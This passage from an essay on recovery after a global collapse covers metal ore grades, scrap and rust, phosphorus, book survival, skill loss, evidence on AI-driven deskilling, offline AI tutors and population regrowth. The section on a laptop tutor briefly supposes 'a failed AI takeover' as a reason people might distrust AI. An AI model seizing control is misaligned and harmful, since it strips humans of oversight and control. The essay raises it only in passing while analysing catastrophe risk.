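In Chile, the largest copper producer, a tonne of copper took 36.2 gigajoules in 2024, or about 10,000 kilowatt-hours, according to Cochilco's *Consumo energético de la minería del cobre al año 2024* (2025), a survey by the state copper commission covering 98% of national output. Energy use per tonne was 51.5% higher than in 2010. The average ore grade fell from 0.75% to 0.62% over the same period, which by itself would have raised the ore needed per tonne of copper by only 21%. Deeper pits, longer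 hauls, harder rock and pumped seawater account for much of the rest. Open-pit mining and concentrating used 71% of the industry's energy, and smelters and refineries used about 6%.

The mines use seawater because many of them are in the Atacama Desert, where survivors would have no reason to start. *Water, energy pressures are driving up Chile's mining costs* (Ramirez and Holden, 2026) reports that desalinated water costs ten times as much as groundwater, and that one pipeline carries water 170 kilometres to a mine 3,200 metres up.

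Survivors might still be able to get some metal from low-grade ore. Chile's copper concentrators use roughly 3,700 kilowatt-hours of electricity per tonne of copper, which a village waterwheel supplying 16 kilowatts would generate in about ten days. Survivors would find it harder to replace the excavators, the flotation chemicals and the steel balls that grind the rock.

Some deposits have richer ore than the world average, but companies also work huge lean ones, partly because giant machines make them cheaper per tonne to mine than small rich ones. In Cochilco's survey, medium-sized private mines tended to have higher grades and use less energy per tonne of copper. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, people still dig copper ore with hand tools.

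The world is not close to running out of copper either. The US Geological Survey's summary *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026) lists reserves of 980 million tonnes, or about 43 years of mining at the present rate. By 2015, people had mined about 600 million tonnes. Identified deposits still held 1.5 billion tonnes, and undiscovered deposits held an estimated 3.5 billion tonnes. But much of that copper is deep or thinly spread, and survivors would need machinery to get it.

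Old mines could supply some copper without digging. Rainwater that seeps through waste rock often turns acid and dissolves copper. If people run this water over scrap iron, the iron dissolves and copper settles out as a powder. Song China made part of its copper this way. Survivors would have plenty of scrap iron, though each mine would yield only a little copper.

### Iron, aluminium, tin and indium

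Iron ore is far richer than copper ore. In *Global stagnation and regional variations in steel recycling*, Watari, Fishman and colleagues (2025) traced iron through the 30 countries that make over 95% of the world's steel. Their figures for 2019 imply that producing a tonne of iron took about 2.4 tonnes of crude ore, an average grade of 42%. They note that iron miners are also turning to lower-grade ore. Even if the grade halved, a tonne of iron would take only about 5 tonnes of ore, compared with 200 for a tonne of copper. Many countries also have small deposits that supplied local furnaces for centuries but that modern companies ignore. Survivors would run short of charcoal long before iron ore.

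Aluminium ore is plentiful as well, but extracting the metal takes about 14,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity per tonne, and no one could do it cheaply before the 1880s. Survivors would therefore get almost all their aluminium from scrap, which would be very useful because it melts at only 660°C. Flanagan lists aluminium as a substitute for copper in power cables, electrical equipment and car radiators, so the scrap would also ease a copper shortage.

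Tin matters for solder, bearings and bronze. Its ore is heavy and collects in river gravel, and people can separate it by washing. Small teams in Indonesia still mine it this way, but few countries have such gravel. Elsewhere, survivors could melt the solder off old circuit boards, which contain a few per cent tin, a higher share than most tin ore. The solder melts at around 200°C, though the fumes from the boards are poisonous.

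Electronic metals are much harder to obtain. Indium forms the transparent conducting layer in flat screens, but a television holds only about a quarter of a gram, so recovering a kilogram would take about 4,000 televisions and a chemical plant. Indium has almost no ores of its own, and zinc smelters collect it as a by-product, as they do several other minor metals. According to the IEA (2026), makers of ultra-pure gallium, another electronic metal, depend on only one or two specialised equipment suppliers. Survivors could build power grids, radios and picture-tube televisions without either metal, so a shortage would slow them only near the end of recovery, when they were trying to rebuild today's electronics.

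### How much metal is already above ground

The International Copper Association's *New Dynamic Model Provides Global Copper Stock-and-Flow Landscape* (2017) estimates that about 441 million tonnes of copper were in use in 2015. That year 26 million tonnes went into service, and discarded products contained about 12 million. If the stock has kept growing by the same 14 million tonnes a year, it is now about 580 million tonnes, or 70 kilograms per person.

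The table uses about 4 tonnes of steel per person, the lower of two estimates of the stock in use today. According to worldsteel's *World Steel in Figures 2026* (2026), 209 kilograms per person went into new products in 2025, and Watari and colleagues found that 2.8 times as much steel enters use each year as leaves it, so the stock is growing by about 1.1 billion tonnes a year. The lower estimate adds growth to a United Nations panel's figure of more than two tonnes of iron per person, summarised in Wikiwand's *Metal Stocks in Society report*. The panel's figure is over 15 years old, and China has built a great deal since. The higher estimate, about 5 tonnes, subtracts 25 years of growth from a forecast of 71.1 billion tons in use by 2050, reported by AIST (2025), an association of steel engineers.

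For aluminium, about three-quarters of the roughly 1.5 billion tonnes ever made is probably still in use, or 140 kilograms per person.

| Metal | In use per person now | Per survivor if 10% survive | Per survivor if 1% survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 4 tonnes | 40 tonnes | 400 tonnes |
| Aluminium | 140 kg | 1.4 tonnes | 14 tonnes |
| Copper | 70 kg | 700 kg | 7 tonnes |

*Steel flows and stocks in the Global South highlight development gaps* (Watari and Fishman, 2025) cites estimates that a decent standard of living requires at least 2 to 3 tonnes of steel per person for needs such as shelter, transport and sanitation. If 1% of people survived, they would need to salvage less than 1% of existing steel to reach that level.

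The amount of scrap metal per survivor would depend on the catastrophe and the country. A severe pandemic would kill most people and leave all the metal intact. After a long grid failure that half the population survived, there would be only twice as much metal per person as before, and much of it would still be in use in buildings. Half of the 16 countries in Asia, Africa and South America that Watari and Fishman studied have less steel than the minimum for decent living. Even so, a country with one tonne of steel per person would have 100 tonnes per survivor if 1% survived.

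Arepo doubts that scrap would help much, partly because people would have to roam hundreds of miles to collect it. But most scrap is in towns, and survivors could move there, as ironworkers once moved to the forests. At the world average, a town of 50,000 contains about 200,000 tonnes of steel, as much as the pig iron Britain made in 1800.

### Remelting instead of smelting

Remelting scrap saves most of the energy for copper and aluminium, as it does for steel.

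| Metal | From ore (kWh per tonne) | Least heat that melts scrap (kWh per tonne) | Likely use in remelting (kWh per tonne) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | about 10,000 | 190 | 1,900 |
| Aluminium | about 14,000 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Steel | about 5,000 | 380 | 800 |

The last column assumes that copper and aluminium are melted in a crude furnace that wastes 90% of its heat, and steel in a modern arc furnace, using the figures from *The Value of Recycling for Low-Carbon Energy Systems*. The copper saving is larger than the table shows. Chile exports much of its copper before smelting it, so the 10,000 kilowatt-hours excludes some of the energy used in smelting.

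Copper melts at 1,085°C, which a charcoal fire with bellows can reach. Steel melts at about 1,500°C, and melting it in a crude furnace could take more fuel than smelting new iron. Until survivors had enough electricity for an arc furnace, they would do better to cut and forge old steel than to melt it, for example by turning a leaf spring into a chisel, which a blacksmith can do in an afternoon.

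### Rust

Arepo's stronger objection is that much of the metal people have ever refined would corrode into thinly spread particles within about 500 years. The figure comes from *The World Without Us*, Alan Weisman's book about what would happen to the planet if people vanished. The passage Arepo quotes is less bleak than that claim, since it describes aluminium dishwasher parts and stainless steel pans still lying on a forest floor after 500 years.

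How long bare steel lasts in the open depends mostly on its thickness:

years until it has rusted through = thickness ÷ (2 × depth lost from each side per year)

| Steel | Ordinary inland air (5 micrometres a year) | Damp or polluted air (20 micrometres a year) | Salt spray (80 micrometres a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car panel, 1 mm | 100 years | 25 years | 6 years |
| Beam, 10 mm | 1,000 years | 250 years | 60 years |
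| Heavy plate, 25 mm | 2,500 years | 600 years | 160 years |

These rates are typical long-run values for steel that can dry between showers. Steel rusts faster under wet leaves and more slowly under paint or a sound roof. Arepo's 500 years is therefore reasonable for ordinary steel in a damp climate but too short for thick steel in a dry one. It is also too short for copper, which usually loses less than a micrometre a year inland. A bare copper wire 2 millimetres thick would last about 1,000 years, and Roman bronze coins are still found in fields.

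Rust is also a good ore. It is about two-thirds iron by weight, against 42% for the crude ore that companies now mine. The Empire State Building contains about 50,000 tonnes of steel, and if it fell and rusted completely, most of that iron would still be in a heap on one city block. This supports Dartnell's view that people could smelt a fallen skyscraper after a thousand years. By then they would need charcoal to smelt the rust, so they would lose the energy saving from reusing steel. Thin, scattered steel, such as fences and cars on country roads, would mostly be lost.

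What survivors can salvage therefore depends on how long they wait to rebuild:

| Gap before rebuilding | Steel | Copper and aluminium |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | Most beams, rails and machine frames sound, thin sheet rusting | Nearly all sound |
| 500 years | Sound in dry places, elsewhere mostly rich rust | Thick pieces sound, many under soil |
| 3,000 years | Rust, except for the thickest or best-sheltered pieces | Some thick copper left, mostly buried |

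If people lost only industry, they might take decades to rebuild it, and they could salvage nearly all the metal. For people who had also lost farming, Rodriguez's central estimate was an average wait of 100 to 3,700 years, a range that covers the whole table. In her pessimistic case of up to 33,000 years, river silt or ice could bury whole cities. But people could use old metal before they had factories. Farmers would want ploughs and axes from the first year, and whatever they kept dry and oiled would last.

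### What recycling loses

Arepo also argues that recycling itself would use up the metal. If people lose 5% of it each time they recycle it, and do so every ten years, half is gone in about 135 years. We can test this with current data, since the time it takes to lose half depends only on how long goods last and how much of their metal people recover.

| Metal | Share recovered each time | Years in use | Half gone after |
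|---|---|---|---|
| Arepo's assumption | 95% | 10 | 135 years |
| Aluminium in European buildings | 86% | 50 | 230 years |
| Aluminium in European vehicles | 94% | 20 | 220 years |
| Aluminium in European machinery | 64% | 40 | 60 years |
| Aluminium in other European goods | 66% | 12 | 20 years |
| Steel worldwide | 85% | about 40 | 170 years |

The aluminium figures are assumptions from a model of Europe's metal flows in *The Value of Recycling for Low-Carbon Energy Systems*. The recovery rate for steel is Watari and colleagues' figure for 2019, up from 65% in 2000. The 40 years is a rough average life for steel goods. Arepo's rate of loss fits this evidence well, but it is too optimistic for some goods. Furnaces also lose a little metal as slag.

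Arepo's conclusion from it is weaker. Recycling loses only metal in use, and survivors would be using a small part of what was there. Someone who had 3 tonnes of steel and lost 15% of it every 40 years would need about 11 kilograms of new steel a year. A reserve of 400 tonnes would cover that for tens of thousands of years, so rust would destroy far more steel than recycling would. Today's recovery rates also partly reflect how cheap metal is; when iron was expensive, people burned down old sheds to get the nails back.

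Population growth matters more. If a population of 82 million survivors grew by 1% a year, it would reach 8 billion after about 460 years, and the inherited steel would amount to no more per person than today, probably much less. People could mine iron ore again without great difficulty, but they would have to mine copper from even poorer deposits than today's. By then they would probably have the machines to do it, but if civilization collapsed again, the next survivors would inherit less scrap and poorer ore.

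### Alloys, gadgets and concrete

Some of the metal stock is hard to recycle. *The Physics of Sustainability* (2025) notes that a single steel alloy can contain up to 20 elements, many in tiny amounts, and that recyclers can rarely separate them. Copper is the worst contaminant in steel, because ordinary steelmaking doesn't remove it and even a few tenths of a per cent can make steel crack during hot rolling. Shredding a car leaves bits of its copper wiring in the steel.

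Steelmakers put most scrap into bars and beams, which tolerate impurities, and make sheet mainly from ore. Several countries make nearly all their steel from scrap. Recycled iron was 96% of what Thailand's steelmakers used in 2019. Watari and Fishman describe Thailand, Kenya, Ghana and others as pure recyclers, which make reinforcing bar in arc furnaces and import most of the steel they need. Survivors could expect a similar result without the imports, with good bars, rails and girders but poor sheet for car bodies and cans.

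Survivors could get cleaner steel by sorting scrap. A worker who pulls the wiring out of a car by hand gets cleaner steel than a shredder does, and also gets the copper. Rails, ship plate and machine tools are large pieces of known grades of steel that need no separating. With hundreds of tonnes of steel each, survivors could choose only the best, which recyclers today cannot do. Only a third of the iron used in steelmaking worldwide is recycled, because demand for steel keeps growing faster than old steel becomes available. After a collapse that killed most people, there would be far more old steel than people needed.

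Metals in electronics, by contrast, are hard to recover. Each phone or circuit board holds small amounts of dozens of metals, and extracting most of them takes strong acids and chemical expertise. The IEA puts average recycling rates for key energy minerals at only about 10% even now.

Reinforced concrete contains a large share of the world's steel, typically around 100 kilograms per cubic metre. Recovering a tonne of steel means breaking about 24 tonnes of concrete, ten times the weight of ore needed to make a tonne of iron. Demolition workers in poorer countries do this with sledgehammers, then straighten the bars and sell them. Concrete protects steel from rust for decades because it is alkaline. Once air has made it less alkaline, the bars rust, swell and crack the concrete open. Steel left in concrete for longer would therefore be easier to reach but more rusted.

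### Phosphorus

Survivors could salvage metal from ruined cities, but not phosphorus. All plants need it, and no other element can replace it. Farmers spread phosphate on their fields, crops take up part of it, and food carries that part to towns, where much of it goes through the sewers to the sea. Erosion carries more away with the soil. Dartnell has compared modern farming to a pipeline from the land to the ocean. Phosphorus in seabed mud returns to land only when the seabed is lifted above the water, which takes millions of years.

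The remaining phosphate rock would last a small population almost indefinitely. Companies mine about 240 million tonnes a year, and reserves are around 74 billion tonnes, or about 300 years at that rate. A tonne of grain contains roughly 3 kilograms of phosphorus, so someone who lived on 250 kilograms of grain a year would need three-quarters of a kilogram of phosphorus, which is about 6 kilograms of rock. At that rate, 82 million survivors would need about half a million tonnes of rock a year. If crops took up only a fifth of what farmers spread, they would need about 2.5 million tonnes, or 1% of present output.

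Most survivors could not get phosphate rock, however, because about two-thirds of the reserves are in Morocco and Western Sahara. Farmers in Ohio or Hunan would have to rely on recycling and the phosphorus already in the soil.

Decades of heavy fertilising have left many fields in Europe, North America and China with more phosphorus than crops need. Harvesting 2 tonnes of grain per hectare each year would remove about 6 kilograms of phosphorus, and a well-stocked field could supply that for decades. After that, survivors would have to return what they took. Adults excrete nearly all the phosphorus they eat, so spreading human and animal waste on the fields would replace most of it. People would first have to compost the waste long enough to kill parasites. Chinese farmers kept land fertile this way for centuries. Bones are another source. Dry bone is about 10% phosphorus, and one cow's skeleton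 holds around 4 kilograms, as much as 1.3 tonnes of grain removes.

Phosphorus is a harder problem on weathered tropical soils, which bind it so tightly that crops cannot take it up. This weakens the argument for Brazil as a place to rebuild, because much of its farmland was poor savanna until farmers added large amounts of lime and phosphate. But a small surviving population could farm the river valleys and leave the savanna to trees.

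Phosphate would become a serious constraint only if the population grew back into the billions. Farmers would then need mined rock and the sulphuric acid that turns it into fertiliser that crops can use quickly. The IEA says the Middle East supplies about a quarter of the world's sulphur, most of which comes from refining oil and gas. A society without that industry could make the acid by roasting pyrite, a common iron mineral, as chemical works did in the nineteenth century. It would also need ships to bring the rock from North Africa.

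## Knowledge, skills and population

Survivors could make sulphuric acid from pyrite only if somebody knew how. That knowledge might survive in a chemist's memory, in a library book or on a disk, and how long it lasted would depend on where it was kept. Survivors would also need enough people to use it, because a family that spends every day growing food cannot also run an acid works.

### Books, film and disks

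Of the world's 2.6 million libraries, Rodriguez counts about 900,000 in countries without nuclear weapons, and about 700,000 in countries that have no nuclear-armed allies either. She also counts about 80,000 in countries that have extremely dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war.

The last figure overstates how many libraries would stay dry, since countries with deserts usually have most of their towns in wetter areas. Many libraries also hold little besides novels and schoolbooks. But even if only one in a hundred of the 80,000 lasted, 800 would remain.

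Whether a particular book survives depends mostly on how many copies there are:

P(at least one copy survives) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Here n is the number of libraries that have the book, and p is the chance that any one copy lasts and someone finds it. If p is 1%, a chemistry textbook in 1,000 libraries is almost certain to survive, but a furnace-maker's manual in 20 libraries has only an 18% chance. The formula assumes that each copy survives or is lost independently of the others, which would be too optimistic if people everywhere burned books for warmth. Even so, basic science would be very hard to lose, while the details of industrial processes would be lost much more easily because companies keep many of them secret.

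| Medium | Rough life without care | What a reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Acid-free paper, dry and dark | Several centuries | Eyes |
| Acidic paper, common from about 1850 to 1980 | 50 to 150 years | Eyes |
| Good microfilm, cool and dry | About 500 years | A strong lens and a light |
| Hard drive, switched off | 10 to 30 years | A working computer |
| Flash memory, switched off | 1 to 10 years or so | A working computer |

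Damp shortens all these lifespans, and mould can ruin a wet book within weeks. Flash memory stores data as trapped electric charge, which leaks away over time, and faster in heat. The industry standard requires a heavily used consumer drive to keep its data for only a year without power. A hard drive's magnetic record fades more slowly, but its moving parts seize up.

Much of the technical writing of the past thirty years exists mainly as digital files, and most of those would become unreadable within a few decades unless survivors kept copying them. A library that had kept everything on paper would be much more useful to survivors than one that discarded its card catalogue and older journals when it went digital.

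### Skills people lost anyway

People have sometimes lost a skill even though they could see what it produced. Rodriguez describes a case that W. H. R. Rivers published in 1912. People in the Torres Islands of Vanuatu could no longer build seaworthy canoes, and for generations they could not leave. Rivers suspected that canoe-building had belonged to a few specialists who surrounded it with ritual, and that when they died, nobody else felt entitled to try.

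Her other example is Roman concrete. She writes that builders mostly lost the ability to make it and did not regain it until 1824, although the Pantheon was still standing for anyone to study. An English bricklayer patented Portland cement that year, but engineers had rediscovered how to make mortar that sets under water some decades earlier. Even so, the gap was well over a thousand years.

Rodriguez thinks survivors would do better because they would have books, which she says the Romans lacked. But the Romans did have books. The architect Vitruvius wrote down how to mix lime with volcanic ash, and monks copied the text through the Middle Ages. Few builders could read it, few places had the ash, and few rulers could pay for buildings on a Roman scale. Printing has since made books and literacy far more common, so the comparison still favours modern survivors. The Roman case also suggests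 that a recipe is of little use to people who lack the ingredients or have no need for the product.

The best modern case of lost manufacturing knowledge is Fogbank, a classified material in some American nuclear warheads. A plant in Tennessee made it until 1989. When the government wanted more after 2000 to refurbish old warheads, it found that it had kept few records and that nearly everyone who knew the process had retired or left. Engineers built a new plant and followed the old method as closely as they could, but the product was faulty. They eventually found that Fogbank needed an impurity that was in the original raw material but that modern purification removed. The original workers had never known that the impurity mattered. The problem delayed the refurbishment by at least a year and added about $69 million to its cost.

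Those engineers had laboratories, money and old warheads to examine, none of which survivors could count on. But they did eventually succeed, and most industrial products are much less demanding than Fogbank. A village that made slightly impure acid could still use it.

There is encouraging evidence that people can learn practical skills from print. Rodriguez mentions a machinist who built a complete metalworking shop in the 1980s from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap metal. Seven books explain the method, and many readers have since built similar shops. Prisoners in the Second World War made radios from razor blades, pencil graphite and foil from cigarette packets, and civilians in the Bosnian War built floating generators out of car alternators. All of these people had grown up with machines and knew that what they wanted to make was possible, which might not be true of survivors' great-grandchildren.

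### How many learners a craft needs

A skill can also fade slowly in a small group. Rodriguez takes this idea, called the Tasmanian effect, from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Most learners end up slightly worse than their teacher. In a large group, a few learners surpass the teacher through talent or luck, and the next generation can copy them, but a small group may have no such learners.

In Henrich's mathematical version, everyone copies the best practitioner. The skill holds steady if the number of learners is at least:

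N = e^(a/b − 0.58)

Here a is how far the average learner falls short of the teacher, and b is how much learners differ from each other. The craft needs about 80 learners if a is five times b, about 1,700 if it is eight times b, and about 12,000 if it is ten times b. Difficult crafts therefore need far more learners than easy ones.

The relevant population in this formula is the number of people in contact with each other. Eight million survivors spread over all the land outside Antarctica would have about 17 square kilometres each. If they lived in isolated bands of 200, they could keep up hoeing and basketry but probably not surgery. A few towns with regular trade between them would preserve skills much better.

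Archaeologists dispute the example that gave the effect its name. Tasmania's people, perhaps 4,000 of them, lived cut off from the mainland for about 10,000 years and stopped making bone tools, but they may have stopped because they could manage without them. The model also describes learning by imitation, whereas literate survivors could return to a good manual whenever their teachers had drifted from it. Books would help least with the parts of a skill that are hard to write down, and the model fits those parts best.

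### When AI does the work

AI may be reducing the skills people would have when a collapse came. Europa Press reported in *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic told investors Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Each engineer's average daily contribution that quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. People still direct the company's work, but they get much less practice at writing code.

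The most discussed evidence that skills fade comes from doctors. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a study of Polish specialists who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. On some days, they had an AI tool that pointed out precancerous growths. Before the tool arrived, they found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations. After it arrived, that rate fell to 22.4% on days without it.

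The study compared three months before the tool arrived with three months after, and did not assign doctors or patients at random. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that a different mix of patients could therefore explain some of the fall. The review found no other direct evidence that clinicians had lost skill.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same effect. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used such a tool. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% after. The less experienced doctors did better with the tool and, after adjustment for differences between patients, about as well afterwards as they had before.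 With so few doctors, the trial cannot rule out a loss, and its margin of error allows for a fall to about 23% in the experienced group. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, says more research is needed to confirm the effect.

Survivors would completely lose tools they had relied on for years. Lenharo also describes the closest match, a 2018 study of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. By the time they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

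The longest record of how automation affects skills comes from pilots. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), automation leaves their manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to keep track of a situation, work out what has failed and decide what to do next. Operators would need those abilities to restart a dead power grid. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also describes the evidence that AI weakens skills as contested and notes that research on earlier technologies suggests the opposite.

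Beginners may be more at risk than experts. In a randomised trial, Anthropic asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz straight afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things scored well, while those who only had it write or fix the code averaged under 40%.

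If no one new learns a trade, it dies out as the people who know it retire. If careers last 40 years and workers are spread evenly across all ages, a quarter of the experts would be gone after 10 years, half after 20 and all after 40. Nearly all of today's experts would therefore still be working if a collapse came in the next few years, but very few might be left if it came in the 2060s, even if the AI had worked perfectly until then.

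People may keep learning if knowledge still helps them succeed. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analysed about 400,000 coding sessions, found that people who knew more about their subject succeeded more often. But members of every major occupation completed coding tasks nearly as often as software engineers did, which gives people little reason to learn to program.

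So far AI has mostly taken over desk work, hardly any of which would matter in the first years after a collapse. Survivors would need farmers, midwives, smiths and well-diggers. Rich countries lost most of those skills long before AI, when they adopted tractors and piped water. Roughly a quarter of the world's workers still farm, mostly in Asia and Africa, and many of them use hand tools or animals. Robots that did the same work cheaply would put these remaining skills at risk too.

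### A tutor on a laptop

AI could also replace some of the missing teachers. Most people now use AI that runs in companies' data centres, which would stop working without the grid. But the developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download its parameters, the billions of numbers that make it work, and someone with a copy could use it without a network.

The memory a model needs is easy to estimate:

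gigabytes of memory ≈ billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

The table's figures are for models compressed to 4 bits per parameter, a common practice that makes their answers slightly worse. The figures are also based on a 400-watt solar panel supplying about 1.5 kilowatt-hours a day.

| Parameters | Memory | Computer | Power | Panels for 10 hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 GB | Ordinary laptop | 50 watts | 1 |
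| 70 billion | 35 GB | Powerful workstation | 500 watts | 4 |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | Server with eight large graphics processors | 10,000 watts | 70 |

A clinic could easily run the smallest of these. The village in the earlier example could barely run the largest on its 16-kilowatt waterwheel, if it did without most of its lights and someone had salvaged the right server.

The machines would not last long. Chip makers usually design for about ten years of use, though many chips run for twice that. Capacitors, fans and laptop batteries tend to fail sooner. Survivors would have more than a billion computers to strip for parts, and those kept dry and switched off would last longest. If half the remaining laptops in a store of 1,000 failed every ten years, about 30 would still work after 50 years and one after a century. Someone would also have to copy the model to fresh drives every few years,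 before the flash memory lost it.

A language model that kept working for fifty years would be available while the last experts died and their grandchildren grew up. It could translate a German chemistry text for readers in Peru or guide a learner through setting a broken bone. It would also make mistakes, especially if it were small, and a wrong dose could kill somebody. An offline copy of the English Wikipedia takes only about 100 gigabytes and does not make up answers, so a cautious group would want both. Many people would refuse to switch the model on after a failed AI takeover.

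How well such a tutor worked would depend on how people used it. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Practice scores rose 48% for students with an ordinary chatbot and 127% for those with a version that guided them without simply giving answers. On a later exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17% worse than students who had never had AI, and the guided group did no worse. Survivors whose laptops would eventually stop working would need the guided kind, and would need to write what they learned on paper.

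### Would there be enough people?

How long MacAskill's 8 million survivors would take to become 8 billion again depends only on the growth rate, g:

years = ln(8 billion ÷ 8 million) ÷ ln(1 + g)

Growth in turn depends on how many children women have and how many of those children live to become parents. If generations are 28 years apart:

children per woman ≈ 2 × (1 + g)^28 ÷ share of children who survive

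| Growth per year | Years from 8 million to 8 billion | Children per woman if half survive | If 70% survive | If 95% survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6,900 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| 1% | 690 | 5.3 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| 2% | 350 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

Before modern medicine, about half of all children died before adulthood, and the world's population grew by 0.1% a year or less until about 1700. It has grown by 2% a year only for short periods in the twentieth century. But settlers in colonial North America sustained that rate for more than a century, mostly through births, on plentiful land they had taken from its inhabitants. Survivors of a collapse would also have plenty of land.

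Judging by the table, knowledge of hygiene would be extremely valuable. Clean water, soap, latrines and a drink of boiled water, sugar and salt for children with diarrhoea can all be provided without industry. If they raised child survival from 50% to 70%, the population would grow as fast with five births per woman as it would have with seven. Rodriguez expects childbirth to become a leading cause of death again, although survivors who found forceps in a ruined hospital could save some mothers.

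Archaeology provides a rough check on recovery times. Jehn's review draws on Philip Riris and colleagues, who combined radiocarbon dates from 16 earlier studies covering the past 30,000 years. They used the amount of dated charcoal, bone and seeds to estimate population, since larger populations leave more remains. They then fitted a long-term trend for each region and measured how long the population stayed below it after a fall. Most populations took 100 to 500 years to recover, and the slowest took about 2,000. Societies that had declined more often recovered faster. Jehn takes this as a warning, because modern civilization has very little experience of decline.

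These cases are only partly comparable to a global collapse. Few of them are likely to have involved a loss of 99%, and neighbours could resettle an emptied valley, whereas a global collapse would leave no outside population to do so. Returning to a prehistoric trend also meant reaching only a few people per square kilometre. The evidence supports the idea that human populations usually recover, but it is of little use for estimating how fast they would do so after a collapse this deep.

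Jehn also estimated how long the later stages would take. In 23 regional histories, it typically took about 2,500 years to go from simple farming societies to complex pre-industrial ones. Going from there to a modern economy took about 500 years, judging by how the share of workers in farming fell. Jehn allows up to 2,000 more years for farming to become established, for a total of about 5,000 years from foraging to a modern economy, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500.

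That is longer than the 100 to 3,700 years in Rodriguez's central case, mainly because Jehn makes no allowance for inherited books, tools or crops. Much of the slow start in the Near East was spent turning wild plants into crops, a step that survivors with wheat seed could skip. Jehn's figure also assumes favourable conditions and a successful recovery. Jehn thinks a return to a pre-industrial level is fairly likely, but that anything beyond it is quite uncertain.

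### The argument that numbers need not return

Two essays in the anthology *Essays on Longtermism* challenge the idea that a population recovers by itself. Michael Geruso and Dean Spears argue that the exponential growth of the past few centuries was not a law of nature. About two-thirds of people now live in countries where birth rates are too low for each generation to replace itself. Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden reach a related conclusion from standard population models. If each generation is a fixed multiple of the one before, a disaster that kills 99% of people leaves every later generation 99% smaller than it would have been. The population catches up only if people have more surviving children when there are fewer people.

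A small population that kept the low birth rates common today could dwindle. Suppose 8 million survivors had 1.5 children per woman, below the roughly 2.1 needed to keep their numbers steady. Each generation would be about 71% as large as the last, and after ten generations, or 280 years, fewer than 300,000 people would be left.

Geruso and Spears add that progress depends on population size, since more people have more ideas. The world now has roughly 9 million researchers. The same share of 8 million survivors would be about 9,000 people across all the sciences. The survivors would also be too small a market to support most specialised trades. Great Britain was industrialising in 1801 with only about 10 million people, but it was trading with a world of about a billion.

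The usual reply is that groups who have more children eventually make up most of the population. If 99% of the 8 million belong to a group that shrinks by 30% each generation, and the other 1%, perhaps a strict religious community, grows by 50%, the total falls to about 1.8 million after 170 years. The two groups are then about equal in size, and the total passes 8 million again after roughly 320 years. The Amish, a traditional Christian community in North America, have grown in this way from about 5,000 people in 1900 to around 400,000 today.

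This works only if children keep their parents' customs. Many leave such communities, and birth rates have fallen in most religious groups as they became richer and better educated. If enough children left in every generation, the group would stop growing.

After a collapse, much of what now keeps families small would disappear. Contraceptives would run out, few people would spend their twenties at university, and children would be useful on a farm from an early age. A society that farmed by hand would probably have birth rates like those of earlier societies that did, and the danger would be that too many children died. The argument about low birth rates applies much better to a slow decline in which people keep their comforts, as in MacAskill's example of a world that bans AI while its birth rates fall.

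Survivors could copy old inventions without having new ideas, but a small population could not train the thousands of specialists a modern factory needs. Copying would take people quickly to the technology of about 1850. Computer chips would probably have to wait for a much larger population, perhaps of hundreds of millions. Growing from 8 million to 500 million takes about 420 years at 1% a year.

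### Making an archive that people can use

Planned archives could make up for the loss of some specialists. According to Rodriguez, after the bombing of Hiroshima, Harvard's president, James Conant, asked its chief librarian, Keyes Metcalf, about microfilming the printed record of civilization and burying ten copies around the country. Metcalf worked out a plan for 500,000 volumes, or 250 million pages. At roughly 2,500 pages a reel, one copy would have taken about 100,000 reels, which would fit in a shipping container. They dropped the idea because they feared a public panic and expected libraries in university towns to survive anyway.

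Modern archives last longer but are harder to read. The software company GitHub has stored a snapshot of its users' code in an Arctic mine, on film that should last 500 to 1,000 years. Engineers can write data into quartz glass or DNA, but reading the glass takes a special microscope and decoding software, and reading DNA takes a laboratory, so people trying to rebuild industry couldn't use either. Some groups have sent archives to the Moon, where only a society with rockets could retrieve them.

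Ink on acid-free paper would suit survivors better, as would text etched in metal that can be read with a simple lens. Language change would be a fairly small problem for the first few centuries. English readers today can follow Shakespeare, who wrote 400 years ago, and, with a glossary, Chaucer, who wrote 600 years ago, but Old English, from about 1,000 years ago, is a foreign language to them. Nobody could read Egyptian hieroglyphs for some 1,400 years, until scholars deciphered them using the Rosetta Stone, which carries the same text in Greek. An archive for the distant future should therefore repeat its main texts in several languages and use plenty of pictures. The Long Now Foundation has etched thousands of pages in more than a thousand languages on to a nickel disc for this purpose.

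A secret vault of manuals is safe from looters, but survivors may never find it. Many ordinary copies in schools, churches and town halls would be more useful, because people who consulted a farming manual every spring would notice when it was falling apart and copy it out.

A set of 5,000 practical books at $20 each costs $100,000, so 1,000 sets would cost $100 million before storage. That is a small fraction of the price of keeping one large coal mine closed.

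Most existing textbooks would serve survivors badly because they are written for readers who can order materials such as acid from a supplier. A manual for starting from nothing has to begin with materials people can find, and somebody has to test it. The Fogbank engineers discovered what their records lacked only by trying to follow them. The manual's publishers could give each chapter to untrained volunteers who have only scrap to work with and no way to call for help, then watch where they get stuck.

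## How the chance of recovery changes the priority of AI risks short of extinction

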